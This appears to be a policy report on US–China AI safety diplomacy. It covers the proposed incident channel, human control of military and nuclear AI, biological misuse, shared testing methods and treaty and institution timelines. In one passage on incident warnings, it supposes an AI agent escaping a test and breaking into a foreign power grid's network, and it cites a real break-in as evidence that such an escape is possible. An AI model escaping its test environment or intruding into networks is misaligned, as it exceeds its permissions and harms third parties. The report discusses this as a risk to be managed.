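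Both governments spoke of a "next" meeting of the dialogue in or by November, so they probably count the September talks as the first. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent promised the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. But the summit is a conversation between presidents, and neither government has publicly confirmed a working session of officials who understand the technology.

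The military understanding is less clear because Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses its target, while the second could leave that choice to software as long as a person had ordered the attack.

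VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither version appeared in any written statement after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi asked for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. That account is compatible with what Bessent said but much less specific.

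When Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

#### How soon could the channel work?

The two countries' new Board of Trade, which came out of the May summit, gives a rough idea of how long it takes to start a body the presidents have announced. In September the White House said the board had begun operating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese commerce ministry dated its inaugural meeting to 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the incident channel also takes six months, it will open around March 2027. One example is weak evidence, and a phone line needs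 less preparation than a tariff negotiation.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. AI may get little of their attention, because they still have tariff cuts to settle and their trade truce expires on 10 January. The United States wants to keep new AI oversight bodies out of the G20, but the two presidents could still make a bilateral announcement on AI.

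### Rivalry and the chip rules

In his APEC speech, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported, and promised not to allow such regulation, according to Interfax-Ukraine. That same week, he announced joint guardrails with Xi. The two positions are consistent if he objects to other countries or a UN body having a say over American companies, which a deal between two presidents avoids.

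Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported. A warning channel would cost far less than that, but a cap on the size of training runs probably would not.

China hasn't offered to slow down either. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, it aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen concerned safety risks and human control, and included no offer to limit the pace of development.

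The dispute over chips makes any larger bargain harder. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and the most advanced model Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. But Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad that have better chips. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the US Commerce Department moved to stop this on 16 November by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

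The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. China could, for example, resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since its suspension of the ban was about to expire, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Chip export rules have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI safety, at least while both presidents want good relations. In July 2024, China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan, but it did not suspend safety talks over chips. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport and asked for coordination on AI risks, and the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips.

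Relations may be harder to protect in 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts worried the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would test the détente. Democrats, who gained ground in the November midterm elections, have signalled that they want stricter chip controls. Some also want much stricter AI safety rules, so a Congress more worried about AI could make an agreement with China harder to reach.

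In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, says he thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent said much the same from the American side when he called competition and human control of military AI two very different matters. The two are fairly easy to separate when the subject is a phone line, but much harder when an agreement would affect who has the better models.

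### Five subjects, from the most shared interest to the least

#### Warning of incidents

A warning requires little of either government and could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. Chinese officials might think the American government had attacked them. If Washington called first and explained what had happened, they would have a reason to investigate before retaliating. The Hugging Face break-in shows that such an escape is possible.

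For the channel to work, officials must decide what counts as a serious incident, how quickly to report it and what to disclose. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear in September what would count as a serious incident and what would be disclosed. A government also can't warn of an incident that a company hasn't reported to it. Even if it knows what happened, it might hesitate to tell a rival about a security failure, and the rival might not believe the explanation.

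China has refused to talk to the United States during past disputes, even though both sides had working equipment. This record is less encouraging than that of the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, the Cold War "red telephone" with which some people have compared the channel. China cut off several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

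The September agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications may help. The two countries will likely have a channel that works in routine tests by the end of 2027, but it is much less certain that anyone would answer it during a crisis over Taiwan.

#### Keeping AI out of nuclear command

Neither the United States nor China wants a software error to start a nuclear war, and their presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Repeating that statement would be easy. In Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and the United States and China could use it to add Russia to the commitment.

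The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could comply with it and still decide to launch because an AI system had misread radar data and reported incoming missiles. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a stronger promise, to keep human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. China would have to disclose more about its nuclear systems to make the same promise credible.

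Beijing has been reluctant to enter nuclear arms talks while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and Chinese experts repeated that objection after Shenzhen. A commitment on human control should be easier to accept because it would not limit the number of warheads, but verifying it could still raise the same worries about secrecy.

Agreement is less likely outside nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Both militaries therefore have reasons to resist a strict reading of Bessent's first version. Liao supports clear limits, but he said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios,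 negotiators would struggle to identify which decisions must involve a person.

It is quite plausible that by the end of 2027 the United States and China will renew their statement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This would make the existing promise harder to abandon, but it might not change much in practice, since neither government has announced any plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

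#### Biological misuse by third parties

Neither government gains if a terrorist group uses a model to make a dangerous pathogen. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, lists access to knowledge about biological weapons as a risk of AI, and American developers test their models for the same risk. After the Washington summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). He did not mention biology specifically.

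The two countries would first disagree about the remedy. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards. An effective agreement might have to define when a model is too dangerous to publish, and that would burden Chinese companies more than American ones that keep their best models closed. Bessent has already described Chinese models as dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks. If American officials raise the issue as an accusation, Beijing is less likely to treat it as a shared problem.

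As a first step, both governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. This would make it harder to use an AI model's advice to make a pathogen, and neither side would have to reveal anything about its AI.

Cooperation between the United States and China on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is a precedent. Cui sees it as proof that the two countries can act on common interests. But it still took a bargain, in which the United States halved a tariff on Chinese goods in late 2025 in return for Chinese action on the chemicals used to make the drug.

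A general statement on biological misuse could come by the end of 2027. Common limits on publishing model weights are unlikely by then.

#### Shared testing methods

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. But these documents show what governments and companies are willing to say in public, which may be more than they are willing to do with a rival.

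What the United States and China can agree on depends largely on what they would have to share. For a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack, for example, they could agree on how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and how testers score it. This would make their results easier to compare without revealing much. Sharing the test questions would be riskier, because a developer could train its model to do well on them. The results would be even more sensitive, since they could show a rival which capabilities to copy or which weaknesses to attack.

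*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and research on verification are among the more suitable subjects.

Testing has also become part of the competition. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less secure than American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the finding to warn against relying on foreign AI. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that anything they shared would be used in similar warnings.

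The exchange of practices that Bessent expects will therefore probably be limited to procedures, at least at first. It is realistic to expect a few meetings between technical specialists by the end of 2027. Joint tests of each other's unreleased models would need far more trust than either government has shown.

#### Limits on development

Limits on training are the most ambitious of the five subjects, and the one where the two governments' interests conflict most. China is unlikely to accept a limit that keeps it in second place, while Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead". Each would also want proof that the other was complying, and the methods for verifying this are still in development.

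In his study, Guest assumed that this kind of agreement would first need a "risk awareness moment", when political elites, and probably the public, became so worried about extreme risks that drastic measures were possible. If that happened in both countries, and advocates pushed hard for an agreement, he estimated a 40% chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously, based on multiplying two estimates of 60% and 70%. His reasons for doubt included mistrust of China's compliance, the burden of the rules and disputes over verification.

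He then expected a signed agreement about four years after the moment of alarm, with a 90% range of two to eight years. If the alarm came at the end of 2026, his central estimate would put the signing at the end of 2030. Even the low end of his range would put it at the end of 2028, a year after the end of 2027. These are one researcher's judgements, made before the incidents of 2026, and he found no good historical data on how often proposed agreements succeed. They are still useful because they separate the chance of serious talks from the time needed to finish them.

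Some American politicians are already alarmed. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. The president and his treasury secretary plainly disagree with her.

Guest thought that alarm in only one of the two countries might be enough, because that country could offer the other something in return for its agreement. If Washington became the more worried side, the obvious offer to Beijing would be access to better chips. But the United States is currently moving in the opposite direction. On 20 November, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell it none.

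## How long does a binding treaty take?

A cap on training runs would probably have to be binding, since neither the United States nor China is likely to hold back its own developers in return for a voluntary promise. No state has yet joined a treaty that limits frontier AI development, so the best guide to timing is how long treaties on other subjects have taken.

The table covers ten treaties and measures time from when governments decided to open talks on a binding text. This leaves out the years of discussion that often came first. For example, diplomats had discussed the high seas at the UN for about nine years before the General Assembly decided in 2015 to develop a treaty. The table shows each treaty's status at the end of January 2026, when the high seas treaty had just become the sixth of the ten to enter into force.

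| Treaty | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Aug 1921 | Feb 1922 | Aug 1923 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | Oct 1996 | Sept 1997 | Mar 1999 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Mar 1985 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nov 1965 | June 1968 | Mar 1970 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
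| High seas treaty | June 2015 | June 2023 | Jan 2026 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Feb 1984 | Sept 1992 | Apr 1997 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Jan 2022 | May 2024 | Not yet | 2.4 | Over 4 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Aug 1993 | Sept 1996 | Not yet | 3.1 | Over 32 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | Not yet | 3.5 | Over 4 |
| UN cybercrime convention | Dec 2019 | Dec 2024 | Not yet | 5.0 | Over 6 |

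Some of the starting dates are debatable. The Washington treaty had no UN mandate, so its duration is counted from President Harding's formal invitation to the other naval powers. Chemical weapons talks began well before 1984, but the negotiating forum in Geneva did not agree to begin full negotiations until that year.

Governments took between six months and eight and a half years to adopt these texts, with a median of about two years and ten months. The six treaties in force took between two and 13 years from mandate to entry into force, with a median of about four years. That median understates the typical time because it excludes the four treaties that had not yet entered into force. If the time those four had taken so far is included, the median for all ten is already more than four and a half years.

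The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, needed less than two and a half years to agree on its AI convention, so AI is not too complicated for treaty drafters. But the convention sets no limits on training, and critics objected to its exceptions for private and military activities, according to Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*. By February 2025, the United States had signed the convention but the Senate had not approved it, and China had not joined. A treaty on frontier models would have to require more of both countries.

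### Counting forward from 2027 and 2028

Suppose governments agreed on a mandate for a frontier AI treaty in January 2027 or January 2028 and then moved at the pace of these ten.

| Pace | Mandate in January 2027: adopted | In force | Mandate in January 2028: adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | July 2027 | January 2029 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| Median | November 2029 | Early 2031 | November 2030 | Early 2032 |
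| Slowest | Mid-2035 | Early 2040 | Mid-2036 | Early 2041 |

The median dates for entry into force are based only on the six treaties, out of ten, that have entered into force. Including the other four would push the medians past August 2031 and August 2032.

A treaty would have to move faster than any of the ten treaties to be in force by the end of 2027. Even adopting a text by then would require the pace of the Washington conference, where five naval powers bargained over battleships. A treaty could be in force by the end of 2031, but the process would need to start early, because a one-year delay in the mandate would move the median date for entry into force from just before the end of 2031 to just after it.

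Assuming a start in January 2027 is also optimistic. No forum is due to vote on such a mandate by then, and the UN's Global Dialogue in May 2027 is only for discussion. The second pair of columns is more realistic, but it still assumes that governments will agree within about a year to negotiate a binding agreement.

### The talks that failed

All ten treaties in the table reached an agreed text, so the table can't be used to estimate the chance of failure. Two well-known negotiations had a mandate but never produced a treaty.

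The closer parallel to frontier AI is the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 convention banned biological weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect laboratories. In September 1994, its members set up a group to draft a binding protocol to fix this. The main difficulties were that a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and that companies feared inspectors would expose their trade secrets.

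By the spring of 2001, the chairman of the group negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention had a compromise text of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said the inspections would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed almost seven years after the group received its mandate, and the convention still has no inspection system. A frontier AI developer could make the same complaint about inspectors who want to see its models and training methods.

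The other case is a proposed ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons). States agreed on a mandate to negotiate it in March 1995, but under the consensus rule they have never begun sustained negotiations.

Three of the ten treaties in the table, or 30%, entered into force within four years of their mandate, the time between January 2028 and the end of 2031. Including the two failures lowers the share to three of 12, or 25%. If failed talks were as common as successful ones, it would be three of 20, or 15%. Nobody knows the true ratio of failed to successful talks because, as Guest found, good data is lacking.

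All of these percentages also start from a mandate, which may be the hardest part to get.

### Autonomous weapons: 13 years without a mandate to negotiate

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human input, since 2013. That year the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, Christof Heyns, warned about them in a report to the Human Rights Council. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) then agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in 2014, according to the UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*.

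After two more informal meetings, the members set up a formal expert group in 2016. Its job was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", so it had no authority to negotiate a treaty. UNODA lists 62 days of meetings between 2017 and 2023. The group produced 11 guiding principles in the first three years. In 2021 it met for 20 days, more than in any other year on the list, but adopted no substantive report. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reported at the time that most states had called for a binding instrument, but that a small group including Britain, India, Russia and the United States had used the consensus rule to block progress.

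In 2023 the experts agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. The CCW's members had affirmed much the same two years earlier, and the prohibition already follows from existing law.

#### The 2026 deadline

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, according to UNODA's *What are LAWS?*. The instrument would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate other autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes his deadline as one for launching negotiations, an easier target, but states missed that too.

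Support for a treaty on AI weapons was wide by the autumn of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the CCW committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to move to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine countries abstained.

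Support for binding rules is lower than the vote suggests, since the resolution asked for "an instrument" without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Mother Jones (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pressed for quick adoption of binding rules at the November conference. That is still a large majority of the CCW's 128 parties and would probably have been enough under a two-thirds rule.

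#### The outcome of 21 November 2026

The UN conference on autonomous weapons, which decides by consensus, dropped the word "negotiate" from its draft on the final night and gave an expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

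The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold, who publishes reports with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to go elsewhere.

The previous mandate helps to settle who is closer to the truth. In 2021 the members told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Five years later they replaced "possible measures" with "an instrument" and added a date. This is progress, because the group now has to produce a single text. But Russia and the United States can still veto its contents and stop it from becoming binding.

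The CCW's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war, entered into force three years after its adoption in November 2003. If the talks go well and the CCW adopts a binding protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028, at that pace it would take effect at the end of 2031, 18 years after Heyns's report. It would bind only the states that ratified it.

Frontier AI talks wouldn't have to go through the CCW, and they might attract more support from military powers, since no government wants to lose control of its own systems. The CCW case is still a bad sign, because the United States was among the main opponents and the weapons spread while the experts met.

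### What separated the fast treaties from the slow ones

Having more parties does not always make a treaty slower to negotiate. Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, while about 90 states took part in the final landmine talks in Oslo in September 1997, which finished in under three weeks. The chemical weapons talks had about 40 members and took more than eight years. The landmine talks were fast because Canada had invited only governments that already wanted a ban.

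Their voting rule also prevented any single state from blocking the treaty. At Oslo, the United States demanded several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea, and the other governments refused. The United States, China and Russia never joined. The landmine treaty was quick partly because it went ahead without these large military powers. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave because of the threat from Russia.

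States can also avoid the need for consensus late in the process. In August 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Geneva forum where states had negotiated it. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to three. But the treaty enters into force only once 44 named states have ratified it. India is one of them, as are China and the United States, which have signed but not ratified. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, although it has an organisation that monitors the world for nuclear explosions.

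The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier to bring into force because it required ratification only by Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and any 40 other countries. Washington and Moscow also wanted the same thing, and they submitted identical drafts in August 1967. This is the most encouraging precedent for frontier AI, because two rivals wrote most of a treaty together during the Cold War. They did so because both would lose if more countries got the bomb. But the treaty mostly restricted other countries, whereas a cap on AI training would restrict the rivals negotiating it.

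It is easier to give something up if there is a substitute. The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell replacements. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. A developer barred from training a larger model has no replacement to sell that does the same job. This is less of a problem for narrower rules, because a company that has to report incidents or test for biological risks can still sell its models.

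Negotiators also save time if they don't have to invent a way to check compliance. The naval powers could count each other's battleships, and the Washington treaty listed by name the ships each country could keep. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. The chemical weapons negotiators had to design inspections of private factories from scratch, which is one reason they took so long. An AI treaty that limited training would be closer to the chemical case, unless researchers developed ways to check compliance before talks began.

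#### Framework treaties

Governments can adopt a text sooner if they leave the difficult parts for later, as they did with the World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco control treaty. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* reports that the treaty's members added a protocol on the illicit tobacco trade in 2012, and that it entered into force in 2018. That was 15 years after the parent treaty of 2003. According to the same article, treaty talks are expensive, can fail or produce an unworkable text, and bring benefits only in the relatively distant future.

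The Pandemic Agreement shows how postponing a central dispute can delay a treaty. The WHO's members adopted the main text in May 2025, but it could not open for signature until they had agreed on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines. The United States had left the talks four months before the adoption.

Some advocates of an AI treaty argue that governments can start before settling the details if they share a clear goal. The history of nuclear treaties supports this argument, since states dealt with testing, proliferation and arsenals in separate agreements over decades. But governments don't yet share a clear goal on frontier AI. Some want to stop superintelligence, others want common tests, and the American president mostly wants to win the AI race. A framework treaty adopted by 2030 could easily contain only principles and leave the limits on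 developers to a protocol in the 2030s.

### Getting an agreement through Washington

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are present. No recent president's party has held that many seats, so a treaty needs support from both parties.

The United States has taken anywhere from months to decades to approve arms control treaties, and has rejected at least one. The Senate consented to the Washington Naval Treaty within two months of signature, but France delayed its entry into force. New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, took a little over eight months from signature to Senate consent in 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years, and the Senate approved it only five days before it entered into force. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare in 1925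 and ratified it in 1975. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48.

A president can avoid the two-thirds vote through an executive agreement, which still binds the country under international law. In one of the two main types, both houses of Congress approve the agreement by ordinary majorities. Richard Nixon used this type for the 1972 interim agreement on nuclear missiles, which entered into force about four months after he and Leonid Brezhnev signed it. In the other type, the president acts alone, under his own constitutional powers or an existing law.

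The president alone could agree to an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods. A cap on training would be harder. American law bars the government from agreeing to limit the country's armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with the approval of Congress, and opponents would argue that this covers limits on the most capable AI models. The president would also need legal authority to give orders to private companies. Existing powers over exports or national emergencies might be enough, but the companies could challenge their use in court.

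The other weakness of an agreement made without the Senate is that the next president can reverse it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, and Donald Trump has since pulled the United States out of it twice (Harvard International Review). China would have good reason to ask for something more durable before it gave up a training run.

China's ratification is less of an obstacle. The standing committee of its parliament approves important treaties and has little reason to resist a deal the party leadership has already accepted.

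### Guest's estimate for limits on AI training

*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) contains the most detailed forecast for an agreement of this kind. Its hypothetical agreement is called CHARTS, short for "Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards". CHARTS would ban large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful but misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend). Members would verify compliance, partly by inspecting data centres, and would stop exports of AI chips to non-members.

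He started with the average negotiating times for five types of agreement and estimated that a treaty would take four years from alarm to signature, with a range of two to eight.

| Type of agreement | Weight | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
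| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it a little because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. Leaving out one type of treaty, the safeguards agreements, would lower the average to 3.3 years. But those agreements are about letting inspectors in, which CHARTS would also require, so there is a good case for keeping them in.

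The averages are similar to the median time to adoption in the table of ten treaties, which is two years and ten months, and they have the same flaw of including only agreements that states completed. They also cover slightly different periods, since the average for multilateral agreements counts from the first written proposal and the average for safeguards agreements counts until entry into force.

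Guest thought there was a 70% chance that CHARTS would be fully in force or mostly followed in practice within six months of the two governments signing it. This is much faster than the treaties in the table, whose median gap between adoption and entry into force was 20 months. He assumed that governments afraid of a catastrophe would start complying before the formalities were over. He said that two more months of thought could move his 70% estimate to anywhere between 40% and 80%, and that complicated verification was the most likely cause of delay. He thought there was at least a 40% chance that the agreement would at first be less formal than a treaty, which would avoid the Senate vote.

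All of this applies only if the moment of alarm comes before any catastrophe. His 40% chance of serious negotiations also assumes that advocates push hard, which he thought would take 20 to 30 people from a field of about 100 at the time.

If the alarm came in both countries at the end of 2026, his figures together imply about a 28% chance that the governments would sign by the end of 2031, and roughly a one in six chance that they would also be following the agreement by then. The chance that they would sign by the end of 2027 would be close to zero. This rough forecast depends on his judgement in 2023 and leaves out the chance that the alarm never comes. In November 2026, neither president was talking as if he had become alarmed.

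### Do treaties work once they are in force?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to answer this for treaties in general in a 2022 study, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects among 24,096 records, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. They combined the results of the 82 better ones.

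Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, suggests that enforcement mechanisms could make other treaties more effective. In the study it summarises, enforcement was the only design choice that showed this potential. Treaties that had an effect seemed to achieve it more by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour than through slow legal processes.

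The finding is easy to exaggerate. *Lessons for COP30* describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of only a small fraction of them. The result is also an average. Environmental treaties did poorly as a group, but that group includes the Montreal Protocol.

A better reason to doubt that it applies to frontier AI is that many of the treaties concern human rights, where a government that violates a treaty mainly harms its own citizens and other governments have little reason to retaliate. If China broke a limit on training, the United States would feel threatened and could resume its own training runs or cut off chip sales. An AI agreement would be more like a trade deal in this respect, since trade deals work partly because each side can retaliate.

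The comparison with trade is limited, though, because an exporter notices a new tariff the same day, while a secret training run might go unnoticed for months. Without a reliable way to detect violations, the threat of retaliation is weak, and the agreement would be more like the treaties that failed.

The study's result is more worrying because governments tend to join treaties they already intend to follow, which should make treaties look more effective than they are. Even with this bias, Hoffman and colleagues found little effect outside trade and finance. Breitmeier and colleagues were more positive about environmental regimes, but they also found that compliance often had other causes.

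For an AI treaty, this makes enforcement worth some delay. A treaty without enforcement could be ready years earlier, as the Council of Europe's convention was, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to change what the leading developers do.

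## How long does it take to build an international institution?

A treaty with enforcement usually needs an organisation to check that members comply, and a new organisation can take years to become effective. Three dates matter for any such body: when governments legally establish it, when it has the staff to do the work, and when it can first do the task they created it for. For an inspectorate, the third date comes when inspectors have the right and the means to examine what they need to see.

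| Body | Founded | Staffed | First able to do its central task |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | July 1957 | From late 1957 | February 1972, first full safeguards agreement |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) | April 1997 | From 1993, through a preparatory body | June 1997, first inspections |
| UN climate panel (IPCC) | 1988 | 1988–89, mostly unpaid scientists | August 1990, first report |
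| British AI Security Institute | November 2023 | From mid-2023, as a taskforce | Mid-2024, testing before release |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | No staff of its own | November 2024, first joint test |
| UN scientific panel on AI | August 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026, first thematic brief |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI | August 2025 | Existing UN staff | July 2026, first meeting |
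| China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Agreement signed July 2026 | Still preparing | Not yet |

The AI bodies look quick beside the IAEA, but they have easier tasks. None of them can enter a company's premises without permission.

### From a speech to full nuclear safeguards

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He wanted it to be a bank to which the nuclear powers would hand over uranium for peaceful use. Governments approved the agency's statute in October 1956. The statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, and took effect in July 1957.

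The agency then had a director general and offices in Vienna, but very little to inspect. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. India and the Soviet Union were hostile to inspections in the early years. No global treaty obliged countries to open all their nuclear material to the agency until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970. Finland was the first country to bring a full safeguards agreement into force under the treaty, in February 1972, 18 years after Eisenhower's speech. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community followed in 1977.

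Even then, inspectors mostly checked the material that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries may decline to sign it.

Politics caused most of the delay. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force, the International Atomic Energy Agency needed less than two years to put the first full safeguards agreement into effect, because it already had staff and a decade of practice.

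### Chemical inspectors and climate scientists

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent out its first inspectors about a month after its treaty took effect. It could move that quickly because governments had set up a preparatory commission in The Hague four years earlier, soon after they signed the treaty. While countries were ratifying it, the commission hired staff, trained inspectors and wrote manuals.

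Governments could likewise set up a preparatory commission before an AI treaty takes effect, at the risk of funding a body whose treaty may never enter into force. The nuclear test ban's preparatory commission was set up in 1996, and that treaty is still not in force. Even after an institution is ready to inspect, its work can take a long time to finish. The OPCW did not confirm the destruction of the last declared chemical weapons until July 2023.

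The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was built quickly. Two UN bodies founded it in 1988, and it completed its first report in August 1990. It needed only a small secretariat because scientists wrote the report without pay and most of the evidence was already public. The report helped to start the talks that led to the 1992 climate convention. Despite the panel's quick work, global emissions kept rising for decades.

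### What inspectors can do when a state cheats

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. It covers each one's powers, its governance and a case in which a state broke the rules.

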